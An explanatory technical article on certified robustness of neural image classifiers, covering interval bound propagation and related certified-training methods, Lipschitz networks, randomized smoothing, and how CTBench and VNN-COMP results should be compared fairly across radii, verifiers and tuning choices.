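# Comparing certified-robustness methods fairly: perturbation radius, network depth and the cost of evaluation

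## What does a certified-robustness result measure?

A certified-robustness result proves that a classifier gives the same answer on an input and on every altered version of it, up to a stated size of alteration. Interest in such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, with changes that a person would barely notice but that make an accurate neural network answer wrongly. Researchers first tested their defences against existing attacks, but stronger attacks later broke many of those defences. A proof holds against any attack that stays within the stated size.

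Most work in the field uses small image datasets and compares methods by a single figure, the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably robustly. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reports a best figure of 64.41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, for changes of at most 2/255 to each colour value. That figure depends on both the training method and the program that searched for the proofs.

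### The ball, the margin and a one-neuron example

A classifier takes an input x, computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The permitted altered inputs are all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, which form a ball around x. Here ε is the perturbation radius and the double bars denote a norm, a way of measuring length. Certified training mostly uses the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each coordinate change by up to ε independently of the others. If pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, ε = 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of its 256 levels. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

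For an input x whose true class is y, the margin mⱼ(x) over a rival class j is the score of y minus the score of j, and m(x) is the smallest of these margins. The classifier is right at x when m(x) is positive, and it is robust at x when m(x′) is positive for every x′ in the ball. Verification therefore means checking whether the minimum of m over the ball is positive. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) notes that this problem is NP-hard for neural networks, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

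A toy classifier shows what is at stake. It has one input number and two classes. The true class gets the score 0.1 + ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise, and the rival gets 0.5x. The margin is

m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x.

Let the unperturbed input be 0, so that x ranges over [−ε, ε]. The margin is 0.1 + 0.5x for positive x and 0.1 − 0.5x for negative x, so its minimum is 0.1, at x = 0, whatever the radius. The classifier is therefore robust at every radius, but a given method may not be able to prove this.

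### Three accuracies

Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets right. Certified accuracy is the share that the classifier gets right and a verifier proves robust at the stated radius. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. Adversarial accuracy is the share on which none of the attempted attacks finds an error. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input step by step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball.

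None of these is the quantity one would most like to have, the true robust accuracy: the share of test inputs on which the classifier is right for every perturbation in the ball. But two of them bracket it. A sound verifier never proves a false claim, though it may fail to prove a true one, so certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy. A robust input survives every attack, while a vulnerable input may survive a weak one, so adversarial accuracy cannot fall below it:

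certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy.

Attacks sometimes miss adversarial examples. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an MNIST image of a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify the image as a two.

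The width of the bracket depends heavily on how the network was trained. These are CTBench's figures, in per cent, for three networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. PGD training means training on attacked images; IBP and MTL-IBP are certified-training methods described below.

| Training method | Natural | Certified | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 |
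| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

The two bounds give the IBP network's true robust accuracy to within about a tenth of a point. For the PGD network, they are so far apart that the true figure could be 70% or 7%. Mao and colleagues put its certified figure at about zero because their verifier, MN-BaB, proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. The table therefore doesn't rule out that the PGD network is the most robust of the three. The adversarial column also mixes two kinds of attack. The PGD network was tested with AutoAttack, a standard suite, and the other two with a combination of PGD and the verifier's own search for counterexamples.

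### Interval bound propagation, step by step

The cheapest verifier in common use is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each number in the network by an interval that surely contains it and pushes the intervals through the layers. On the toy classifier it takes four steps:

1. The input x lies in [−ε, ε].
2. ReLU never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to both ends: ReLU(x) lies in [0, ε].
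3. On the linear path, −0.5x lies in [−0.5ε, 0.5ε].
4. Adding the lower ends and the constant gives m(x) ≥ 0.1 + 0 − 0.5ε = 0.1 − 0.5ε.

At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.05, half the true margin. It is positive, so IBP certifies the input. The bound falls to zero at ε = 0.2 and to −0.05 at ε = 0.3. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the input may still be robust.

The loss arises in step 4. ReLU(x) takes its lowest value, 0, only when x is zero or negative, and −0.5x takes its lowest value only when x = ε. No single x does both, but by step 4 the intervals no longer record that the two terms came from the same x. This problem does not occur when each input reaches the output by only one path. For example, Mao and colleagues illustrate IBP with the network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and for inputs between −1 and 1, IBP gives the exact interval, [0, 2].

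Real layers work the same way, with many numbers at once. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, IBP maps the centre μ of the incoming box to Wμ + b and its vector of half-widths r to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU layer, it applies ReLU to both ends of each interval. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Gowal and colleagues also merge the final linear layer with the margin calculation before computing bounds. This tightens the bound when the same hidden unit feeds two classes, because bounding the two scores separately would let that unit be high for one class and low for the other.

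The toy example is not unusual. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) works through a small network whose true worst-case margin is 0.3, while IBP gives a lower bound of −0.6.

### The verifier's share of the score

At ε = 0.3, IBP gives the toy classifier a certified accuracy of 0% on this input. A complete verifier gives the same network 100%. It determines whether the input is robust by treating the ReLU's on and off states as separate cases, a procedure called branch and bound.

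Differences of this kind are large in practice. Gowal and colleagues measured the certified accuracy of one IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 as 44.12% with IBP and 50.02% with an exact solver (converted from the error rates they report). Even the exact figure is slightly pessimistic, because they counted every image that the solver left undecided within its time limits as attackable. The gap is larger for later training methods. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists the published MTL-IBP result at the same radius as 51.35% under an incomplete check and 63.24% under complete verification, a gap of about 12 points, which is larger than the difference between many pairs of training methods.

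Reported certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that one verifier certifies within one time limit, on one network from one training run. CTBench's formal definition slightly obscures this. It calls an input certifiably robust if the classifier is robust there and some sound verifier certifies it. Taken literally, that would make certified accuracy equal to true robust accuracy, because a complete verifier with unlimited time proves every true claim.

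### What certified training minimises

Training enters the score twice, since it determines how robust the network is and also how easy that robustness is to prove. The methods in the benchmarks all start from cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which depends only on the margins:

L(m) = ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)), summed over the rival classes j.

Ideally, each method would minimise the largest value that this loss takes in the ball. Computing that maximum is as hard as verification, so each method substitutes a quantity that is easier to compute. The loss at an attack point never exceeds the maximum, and the loss computed from IBP's lower bounds on the margins is never below it. For the toy classifier at ε = 0.3, the worst-case loss is L(0.1) = 0.644, which a perfect attack finds, while IBP gives L(−0.05) = 0.718.

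IBP training minimises L(b), where bⱼ is IBP's lower bound on mⱼ over the whole ball. Gowal and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary loss on the clean input, κ·L(m(x)) + (1 − κ)·L(b), and lowered κ from 1 to 1/2 during training.

CROWN-IBP uses tighter bounds for part of the training. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) combined IBP with CROWN, a method that encloses each ReLU between straight lines. The loss is L((1 − β)·b + β·c), where c holds the CROWN-IBP bounds and β can fall from 1 to 0 as training proceeds. Straight lines can give tighter bounds because they keep the dependence on x. In the toy example, 0.5x lies below ReLU(x) everywhere, and replacing ReLU(x) with it cancels the −0.5x and leaves the exact minimum, 0.1. A poorly chosen line loses this gain. For example, the flat line 0 gives the same answer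 as IBP.

Müller and colleagues' SABR method applies IBP to a small box around an attack point. Its loss is L(b(x*, λε)), where b(x*, λε) denotes the IBP bounds over a box of radius λε centred at x*. Here λ is a fraction between 0 and 1, and x* is the attack point, shifted to keep the small box inside the ball. With λ = 0.4 and the attack point at 0, the toy loss at ε = 0.3 is L(0.04) = 0.673, between the two extremes.

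TAPS (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*) divides the network into two parts instead of shrinking the input region. It runs IBP through the first part, then searches the resulting box with PGD, using a separate attack for each rival class. The loss is L(t), where tⱼ is the smallest margin over class j that the attack finds in that box. IBP underestimates the margins and the attack overestimates them, so the errors partly cancel. Training multiplies this loss by the IBP loss, so each example needs a low value for at least one of the two. STAPS uses the same procedure and the same form of loss, L(t), but starts from SABR's small box, the input region of b(x*, λε), instead of the full ball.

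The MTL-IBP loss is a weighted sum, (1 − α)·L(m(x′)) + α·L(b), where x′ is an attack point and α is between 0 and 1. De Palma and colleagues proposed it partly to show that a mixture this simple is competitive. With α = 0.5, the toy loss is 0.681.

SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP can all underestimate the worst-case loss, but their certificates remain valid because a verifier produces the proof after training. These methods are designed to avoid the harm done by IBP's overestimate of that loss. In the toy example, training on the IBP loss pushes 0.1 − 0.5ε upwards by raising the constant or shrinking the weight on the linear path, even though the classifier was already robust. Across a whole network, this effect uses up capacity that could have helped to tell classes apart. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture in CTBench reaches 91.27% natural accuracy with standard training, 88.67% with PGD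 training at 2/255 and 67.49% with IBP training. Müller and colleagues report that training with tighter bounds has generally produced worse networks, and they cite work that attributes this to harder optimisation problems.

A network's certified accuracy can be far below its adversarial accuracy. In an experiment on MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues varied the weight on the TAPS loss against the IBP loss. With IBP alone, adversarial accuracy was 93.37% and certified accuracy 93.15%, at an average verification time of 2.3 seconds. With the TAPS loss alone, adversarial accuracy was 94.50%, certified accuracy was 17.50%, and the average time was 817.1 seconds. They could evaluate the TAPS-only network on only part of the test set within two days, so its figures are rough, but that doesn't explain a 75-point drop in certified accuracy. Most likely, the two networks resist perturbations about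 equally well and the verifier failed to prove it for the TAPS-only network, though the attack figures alone cannot establish this.

The choice of verifier also affects how a network should be trained. De Palma and colleagues point out that the best α depends on the verifier used afterwards, with larger values for less precise verifiers. A network tuned for a powerful complete verifier will therefore score poorly under one that needs less compute. Testing a network tuned for the less demanding verifier with the complete one is also unfair, because that network has lost natural accuracy unnecessarily.

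### Certificates from sensitivity and from noise

Two other families of methods do not use this kind of verification. Their guarantees are usually in the ℓ2 norm, and they give a certified radius for each input instead of a yes or no at a fixed ε. For these methods, certified accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

Lipschitz networks limit how fast the output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its vector of scores never moves by more than L times the distance that the input moves. The difference between two scores then changes at a rate of at most √2·L, and the certified radius is

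m(x) / (√2·L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) made early use of this relation between margin and sensitivity, and many later designs fix L at 1 by construction. A large margin does not prove robustness on its own. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, a standard network's margin at a point may be much larger than a Lipschitz network's and still fall to zero within a far shorter distance. Conversely, a network with L = 1 that was trained without regard to the margin gives certified radii that are correct but close to zero.

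Here too, the result depends on the bound as well as the network. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) distinguishes three ways to bound the sensitivity of a margin: √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, the sum of the constants of the two class scores, and a direct estimate of the constant of their difference. In the toy example, these are about 1.58, 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing the margin of 0.1 by each gives certified radii of 0.063, 0.067 and 0.2, even though no perturbation can fool this classifier.

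Randomized smoothing changes the classifier itself. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight ℓ2 guarantee for this construction. In its usual simplified form the certified radius is

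σΦ⁻¹(p),

where p is a lower bound on the top class's share of the vote, and must exceed one half, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a p of 0.9 certifies a radius of about 0.64 and a p of 0.99 about 1.16. The toy classifier answers correctly for every x, so its true vote share is 1 and the formula would allow any radius at all; but p has to come from a finite sample of noisy copies, which keeps it below 1 and the radius finite. For the same reason the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network underneath. With this method Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of answers on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10, against ℓ2 perturbations smaller than 0.5.

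## How are the standard benchmarks set up?

Most papers on certified training report results on the same three datasets, five perturbation radii and small network. These conventions don't specify how long to train each network, how to tune it or which verifier to use, so a table of such results isn't a fully controlled comparison. Mao and colleagues built CTBench, a code library with its own set of results, to control those choices as well. It covers six certified-training methods (IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP) and includes two forms of adversarial training for reference.

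### Five settings and one network

All five settings use the ℓ∞ norm. MNIST contains grey-scale digits, CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, and TinyImageNet contains colour photographs of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. The table gives CTBench's training lengths. An epoch is one pass through the training images. During the warm-up, the training radius grows from zero to its target.

| Dataset | Radius ε | Warm-up epochs | Total epochs | Natural accuracy with standard training (%) |
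|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 20 | 70 | 99.50 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 20 | 70 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 80 | 160 | 91.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 120 | 240 | 91.27 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 80 | 160 | 47.96 |

How hard it is to certify a given radius ε depends on the dataset. An ε of 0.3 is almost ten times 8/255, yet CTBench's best certified accuracy is about 94% on MNIST at 0.3 and about 35% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK* that the scale for MNIST ends at 0.5, where a perturbation can turn any image uniform grey. On TinyImageNet, the network classifies fewer than half of the images correctly even with ordinary training and no perturbation, which leaves little room for high certified accuracy.

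The network is CNN7, which has seven layers with weights, some convolutional (they apply the same small filter at every position in the image) and the rest linear. Batch normalisation and a ReLU follow every layer except the last. The design is the same for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but for TinyImageNet Mao and colleagues double the step by which the last convolutional filter moves, to save computation. They report that the network has over 10 million parameters. Researchers adopted CNN7 because an earlier study found that it outperformed the alternatives in every setting, and later papers kept it so that their results would be comparable.

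Every method in CTBench minimises a loss of the form

(1 − w)·L_nat + w·L_rob + L_reg,

where L_nat is the ordinary loss on clean images, L_rob is the method's own robust loss and L_reg collects penalties that stabilise training, mainly one on the absolute size of the weights. The weight w lies between 0.7 and 1. The radius in the table is the one that the certificate covers, and training may use a larger one. All the networks for MNIST at 0.1 trained at 0.2, and for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the best SABR and STAPS networks trained at 3/255.

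### From network to score

CTBench verifies each network with three programs in order of cost:

1. IBP tries to certify the input.
2. If IBP fails, CROWN-IBP tries with its tighter linear bounds.
3. If that fails too, MN-BaB takes over. This is a branch-and-bound verifier that bounds groups of ReLU units jointly, and it has 1,000 seconds per input.

Since all three are sound, the faster steps save time without distorting the score. How much time they save depends on the training method. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP alone certifies 54.22% of inputs for the IBP-trained network, whose final score is 55.99%. For the MTL-IBP network, IBP alone certifies 0.62%, and the final score is 64.41%.

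Mao and colleagues also ran OVAL, another branch-and-bound program, beside MN-BaB on CIFAR-10 to check whether a different complete verifier would have changed their results. Of 10,000 inputs, 15 were certified by one program and not the other at 2/255, and 9 at 8/255. So two strong verifiers with generous time limits can be nearly interchangeable, though a difference of up to 0.15 points isn't always negligible, since the published scores of STAPS and MTL-IBP at 2/255 are 0.26 points apart.

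### What authors can still choose

A paper can follow all the conventions above and still differ from its competitors in several ways:

- **The verifier and its time limit.** The dataset and radius fix neither of them.
- **The goal of tuning.** Kaulen and colleagues note that CTBench tuned for certified accuracy alone and De Palma and colleagues for the sum of natural and certified accuracy. Most papers disclose neither their objective nor their procedure.
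- **The random seed.** According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained with three seeds and reported the best result. CTBench's main results use one fixed seed. For MTL-IBP at 2/255 that seed gave 64.41%, and the mean over three seeds was 64.00%.
- **The training recipe.** This includes the training radius, the number of epochs, the weight penalties and the strength of any attack used during training.
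- **The images used for tuning.** CTBench follows the literature in training on the training set and certifying on the validation set. Its authors also adjusted the weight penalty until training and validation performance roughly matched, and they describe no third set. The images that guided the tuning therefore apparently produced the scores as well.

Mao and colleagues' main criticism of the literature concerns the first of these choices. Authors often copy the scores of older methods from the original papers, although their own verifier and time budget are different. CTBench's figures show how this can distort a comparison. An older paper that evaluated the IBP network above with IBP bounds would have reported 54.22%. A new paper that compared this figure with its own branch-and-bound result would attribute to its training method 1.77 points that came from the verifier.

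Papers copy results because certification takes a long time. Certifying the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 took about 75 hours on one graphics card, compared with 10 hours to train it. Certifying all six networks in that setting took about 13 days. That is manageable for a benchmark project but a lot to ask of every paper that wants six baselines.

CTBench removes this fault from comparisons among its own results. Its claim to beat the published figures almost everywhere is less well supported, because that comparison again uses scores from different verifiers and budgets. The best-of-three habit, by contrast, favours the older figures.

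### Errors in batch normalisation

Mao and colleagues found two mistakes in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts the mean from the values that one unit produces for a batch of images, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. An image's result therefore depends on the other images in its batch. Certified training usually computes the mean and standard deviation on the clean images and reuses them for the IBP bounds.

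The first mistake affects batches that are too large for the graphics card. The code splits such a batch into parts and adds up their gradients, which should give the same update as the whole batch. But the earlier code normalised each part with its own statistics. Suppose a unit produces the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for four images. Over the full batch, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the value 3 becomes −0.45 and the next ReLU sets it to zero. In a part that holds only 1 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 1, so the same value becomes +1 and passes through the ReLU unchanged. CTBench first runs the whole batch forward to get the full-batch statistics, then computes gradients part by part. The extra pass takes little compute compared with the rest of the training step.

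The second mistake was that, during training, the code ran the PGD attack and computed the robust loss using running averages from earlier batches, but computed the natural loss using the current batch's statistics. The two losses were therefore computed on slightly different networks. According to Mao and colleagues, this prevented training with any w strictly between 0 and 1, which mixes the two losses. CTBench uses the current batch's statistics throughout.

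It is hard to tell how much these corrections improve results, because they also make new hyperparameter values usable, and Mao and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects. They report one partial test, for IBP on MNIST at 0.3. With the published hyperparameters, the corrected code reached 93.18%, compared with 93.10% in the literature, and further tuning raised this to 93.80%. This test gives little information about the second mistake, because IBP training involves no PGD attack.

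The result is more striking on a smaller network with five layers. With the code of De Palma and colleagues, certified accuracy was 81.81% for IBP, 90.87% for SABR and 91.45% for MTL-IBP. With CTBench, it was 92.88%, 92.62% and 92.49%. The order of the three methods reversed, and the gap between first and last shrank from almost ten points to 0.4. Mao and colleagues present this as evidence for their implementation. However, they label the rows "code and hyperparameters", and both sets of results used hyperparameters tuned for CNN7, so the older IBP result may partly reflect settings poorly suited to the smaller network.

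### Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

CTBench leaves out the two families that certify by sensitivity or by noise. Mao and colleagues restrict it to ℓ∞ because, they say, no scalable deterministic training method exists for other norms. Bound propagation is indeed difficult for ℓ2, since an ℓ2 ball loses its shape after one linear layer and one ReLU, and the smallest box around a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. But Lipschitz networks avoid this problem, and their certificates are also deterministic. The leaderboard that Li and colleagues compiled from peer-reviewed papers up to August 2022 lists a deterministic ℓ2 result of 59.16% on CIFAR-10.

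The radius for that result is 36/255, the usual one for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. This is an ℓ2 radius, so it can't be compared directly with the ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by δ gives a total ℓ2 change of δ·√3072, or about 55δ. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 therefore covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.65/255. On MNIST the leaderboard uses ℓ2 radii of 0.5 and 1.58. Lipschitz methods have no standard network like CNN7, because the network is part of the method. Many designs use orthogonal convolutions, which preserve lengths and so have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

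For randomized smoothing, the leaderboard again mainly uses the ℓ2 norm, with a radius of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and radii of 1 and 2 on ImageNet. It also has ℓ1 settings, in which the sum of the absolute changes must stay within the radius. The certificates usually hold with 99.9% confidence. Smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it works with any architecture. This makes a standard network unnecessary but comparisons harder. Mao and colleagues observe that recent smoothing papers differ considerably in architecture, training procedure, hyperparameters and noise distribution, and they suspect that comparisons between them are unfair in the same way.

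### VNN-COMP fixes the networks

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020 by running them on the same networks. Researchers in certified training compare networks instead, and should use the same verifier for all of them.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current format. A benchmark is a set of related instances, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The benchmark's proposer chooses the time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours (two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this). The organisers run all tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. Tools get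 no bonus for finishing early. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points.

VNN-COMP participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. In 2026 this track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and 13 tools competed. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The competition covers image classifiers as well as aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and malware detection.

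α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on graphics cards, won in 2026. It solved 3,164 instances of the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that runs a PGD attack and then tries incomplete bounds, solved 1,551. MN-BaB, the verifier used for CTBench's scores, did not take part.

The competition also tests whether verifiers give correct results, which certified accuracy takes for granted. A bug in a verifier can make its certificates wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, and one for α,β-CROWN, though not all of these were false proofs. A paper on certified training that relies on one verifier has no comparable check. Some VNN-COMP benchmarks are designed to expose verifier errors, with counterexamples hidden where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them.

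VNN-COMP proposers choose instances for their difficulty, so a VNN-COMP score isn't a certified accuracy. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, they removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify. For a new benchmark in 2026, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained with MTL-IBP, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. He then drew ten images for each network: two solved within 10 seconds, two within 100, three that took longer, and three that timed out. In the competition, each tool had six minutes per image on average.

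### How far the first broad benchmark has aged

Li and colleagues ran the first large benchmark of certified robustness, evaluating more than 20 verification and training approaches with one toolbox. They compared deterministic verifiers on a common set of trained networks. For probabilistic methods, they compared the best result that training and verification reached together, because deterministic and probabilistic certificates mean different things. Complete verifiers did best on small networks but were too slow on larger ones, where linear relaxations usually did best. Networks trained for one kind of verification often scored poorly under another.

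Mao and colleagues call this benchmark outdated and cite its best certified accuracies as 89% on MNIST at 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CTBench's best results in these settings are 93.95% and 64.41%, gains of about 5 and 13 points. But the leaderboard in the same work by Li and colleagues already lists 93.20% on MNIST and, among deterministic methods, 60.5% on CIFAR-10. Compared with those results, the gains are only 0.75 and 3.9 points. The figures Mao and colleagues cite probably come from the toolbox's own runs, and the leaderboard's from the original papers.

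Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has since risen again. Ladner and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 66.04% and a natural accuracy of 83.54% for the CNN7 network behind the new VNN-COMP benchmark. CTBench's MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy 1.6 points lower and a natural accuracy of 78.82%. The certified scores come from different verifiers, so part of the 1.6-point difference may not be due to training, but natural accuracy doesn't depend on a verifier.

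There has been no such advance at 8/255. The 2022 leaderboard lists 40.06% at this radius, from a Lipschitz network whose units compute ℓ∞ distances, so it gives certificates directly in that norm. CTBench's best result is 35.41%, and the best in the VNN-COMP report is 35.49%. The Lipschitz network's lead of more than four points in this setting contradicts Mao and colleagues' reason for restricting their benchmark to IBP-based methods, which is that these have "universal advantages" over the others.

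## Why do the gaps between methods change with the perturbation radius?

On CIFAR-10, the newer certified-training methods beat plain IBP by a wide margin at a radius of 2/255, but the margin almost disappears at 8/255. The table gives the CTBench results of Mao and colleagues in per cent, for one architecture and one fixed seed. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds at 8/255.

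| Method | Certified, 2/255 | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99 | 67.49 | 35.28 | 48.51 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11 | 67.60 | 32.59 | 48.25 | 32.49 ± 0.18 |
| TAPS | 61.27 | 74.44 | 35.25 | 49.96 | 34.89 ± 0.40 |
| SABR | 63.61 | 77.86 | 35.34 | 52.71 | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| STAPS | 64.21 | 77.05 | 35.11 | 51.49 | 35.32 ± 0.25 |
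| MTL-IBP | 64.41 | 78.82 | 35.41 | 54.28 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |

MTL-IBP's lead over IBP falls from 8.42 points to 0.13. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP is clearly behind, but the order of the other five methods is mostly noise. STAPS, for example, ranks fifth of the six with the fixed seed and first on the three-seed mean.

The IBP and MTL-IBP networks are about equally robust at 8/255. Their adversarial accuracies, which are upper bounds on robust accuracy, are 35.48% and 36.02%, so the similarity isn't caused by the verifier. The limit for this dataset may be higher than 35%. A network trained with EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, keeps 42.48% adversarial accuracy at 8/255, although the verifier certified none of the ten images tried.

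At 8/255, the methods still differ in natural accuracy, by almost six points between IBP and MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues retuned both and found a smaller difference of 3.2 points. Their IBP network reaches 50.98% natural and 35.35% certified accuracy, and their MTL-IBP network reaches 54.18% and 35.27%.

They also compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP by their Pareto fronts. A Pareto front contains the results in which neither natural nor certified accuracy can rise without lowering the other. When they merged the fronts of all four methods, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks remained at 2/255, while all four methods contributed at 8/255. Other datasets follow the same pattern. Only SABR and MTL-IBP remain on TinyImageNet at 1/255, while IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP remain on MNIST at 0.3.

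Networks with the same number of certified images can differ in which images those are. At 8/255, 4,794 of the 10,000 test images are certified for at least one of CTBench's six certified-training networks, but only 2,268 are certified for all six. Some of this disagreement would presumably also appear between two networks trained with the same method but different seeds.

### How a larger radius constrains the weights

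The toy classifier introduced earlier has the margin m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x, and IBP's lower bound on it is 0.1 − 0.5ε. At ε = 0.4 the bound is −0.1, so IBP fails to certify the input, although the true minimum is still 0.1. The gap between the bound and the true minimum is 0.5ε, which grows in proportion to the radius. In real networks the gap also grows with depth.

If IBP training leaves the constant at 0.1, it has to push the weight on the linear path below 0.1/ε, which is 1 at a radius of 0.1 and only 0.25 at 0.4. Here the change is harmless, because this classifier never outputs the rival class anyway. The cost appears once the network has two classes to tell apart. Take a steeper linear path and a free constant c:

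m(x) = c + ReLU(x) − 1.5x.

The network now predicts the rival class whenever x is above 2c. In the ball around 0, the true minimum of the margin is c − 0.5ε, while IBP's bound is c − 1.5ε. The classifier is robust at 0 if c exceeds 0.5ε, so the decision boundary can be just beyond ε. IBP can prove this robustness only if c exceeds 1.5ε, which moves the boundary beyond 3ε. The network then misclassifies any rival-class image between ε and 3ε.

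This strip runs from x = 0.1 to 0.3 at ε = 0.1, and from x = 0.4 to 1.2 at ε = 0.4. If the rival-class images lie around x = 1, the IBP-trained network loses no accuracy at the smaller radius but misclassifies all of them at the larger one.

Training can avoid the strip by finding weights for which IBP gives tight bounds. The margin c − 0.5x has the same decision boundary, and IBP bounds it exactly because x reaches the output by only one path, so nothing cancels. Such a rewrite is easy with a single input, but a real network presumably needs some cancellation between paths to distinguish classes, and loses accuracy when training removes it.

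CTBench's natural accuracies fit this account. When the radius grows from 2/255 to 8/255, the natural accuracy of PGD-trained networks falls by 10 points, from 88.67% to 78.71%, and that of IBP-trained networks falls by 19 points. Robustness at the larger radius lowers natural accuracy even without IBP, but the loss is about twice as large with it.

Mao and colleagues also measured how much of the network is in use by counting the neurons that clean images activate. On MNIST, TAPS and MTL-IBP keep more neurons active at radius 0.3 than at 0.1, but IBP doesn't. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training keeps more neurons active at the larger radius, but none of the certified-training methods does. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that the newer methods still leave capacity unused at large radii.

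The newer methods constrain the weights less than IBP does, which helps only if the verifier can prove robustness where IBP's bounds no longer can. For the same weights, a larger radius widens every interval in the network, so more ReLUs can be either on or off and the verifier has more cases to split. The obvious way to keep the network provable is to tighten the constraint on the weights again, which makes the newer methods behave much like IBP.

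### Propagation tightness and unstable neurons

Mao and colleagues measured how tight IBP's bounds are on each network using propagation tightness, the width of the optimal output interval divided by the width that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP's interval is as narrow as the optimal one. On the original toy classifier, the true margin ranges over an interval of width 0.5ε and IBP's interval has width 2ε, so the ratio is 0.25. For real networks, they approximate the optimal width by replacing the network with a linear one around each input. They interpret a high value as a sign of strong regularisation, meaning that training has heavily restricted the weights.

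At the small radii, MNIST 0.1 and CIFAR-10 2/255, tightness had a perfect negative correlation with certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At MNIST 0.3 and CIFAR-10 8/255, the relation was unclear. Networks with similar tightness had quite different certified accuracies, and the best network wasn't always the one with the lowest tightness. All networks trained for the larger radii had much higher tightness than those trained for the smaller ones.

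These correlations compare networks from different training methods, which differ in more than tightness, so they can't establish a cause. Varying a single trade-off setting within SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP at 2/255 gives a more controlled comparison. Reducing regularisation at first raised both natural and certified accuracy, but past an optimum, certified accuracy fell sharply while natural accuracy kept rising. So a network can have too little regularisation even at a small radius, and the results at 8/255 suggest that a much smaller reduction is enough to lower certified accuracy there.

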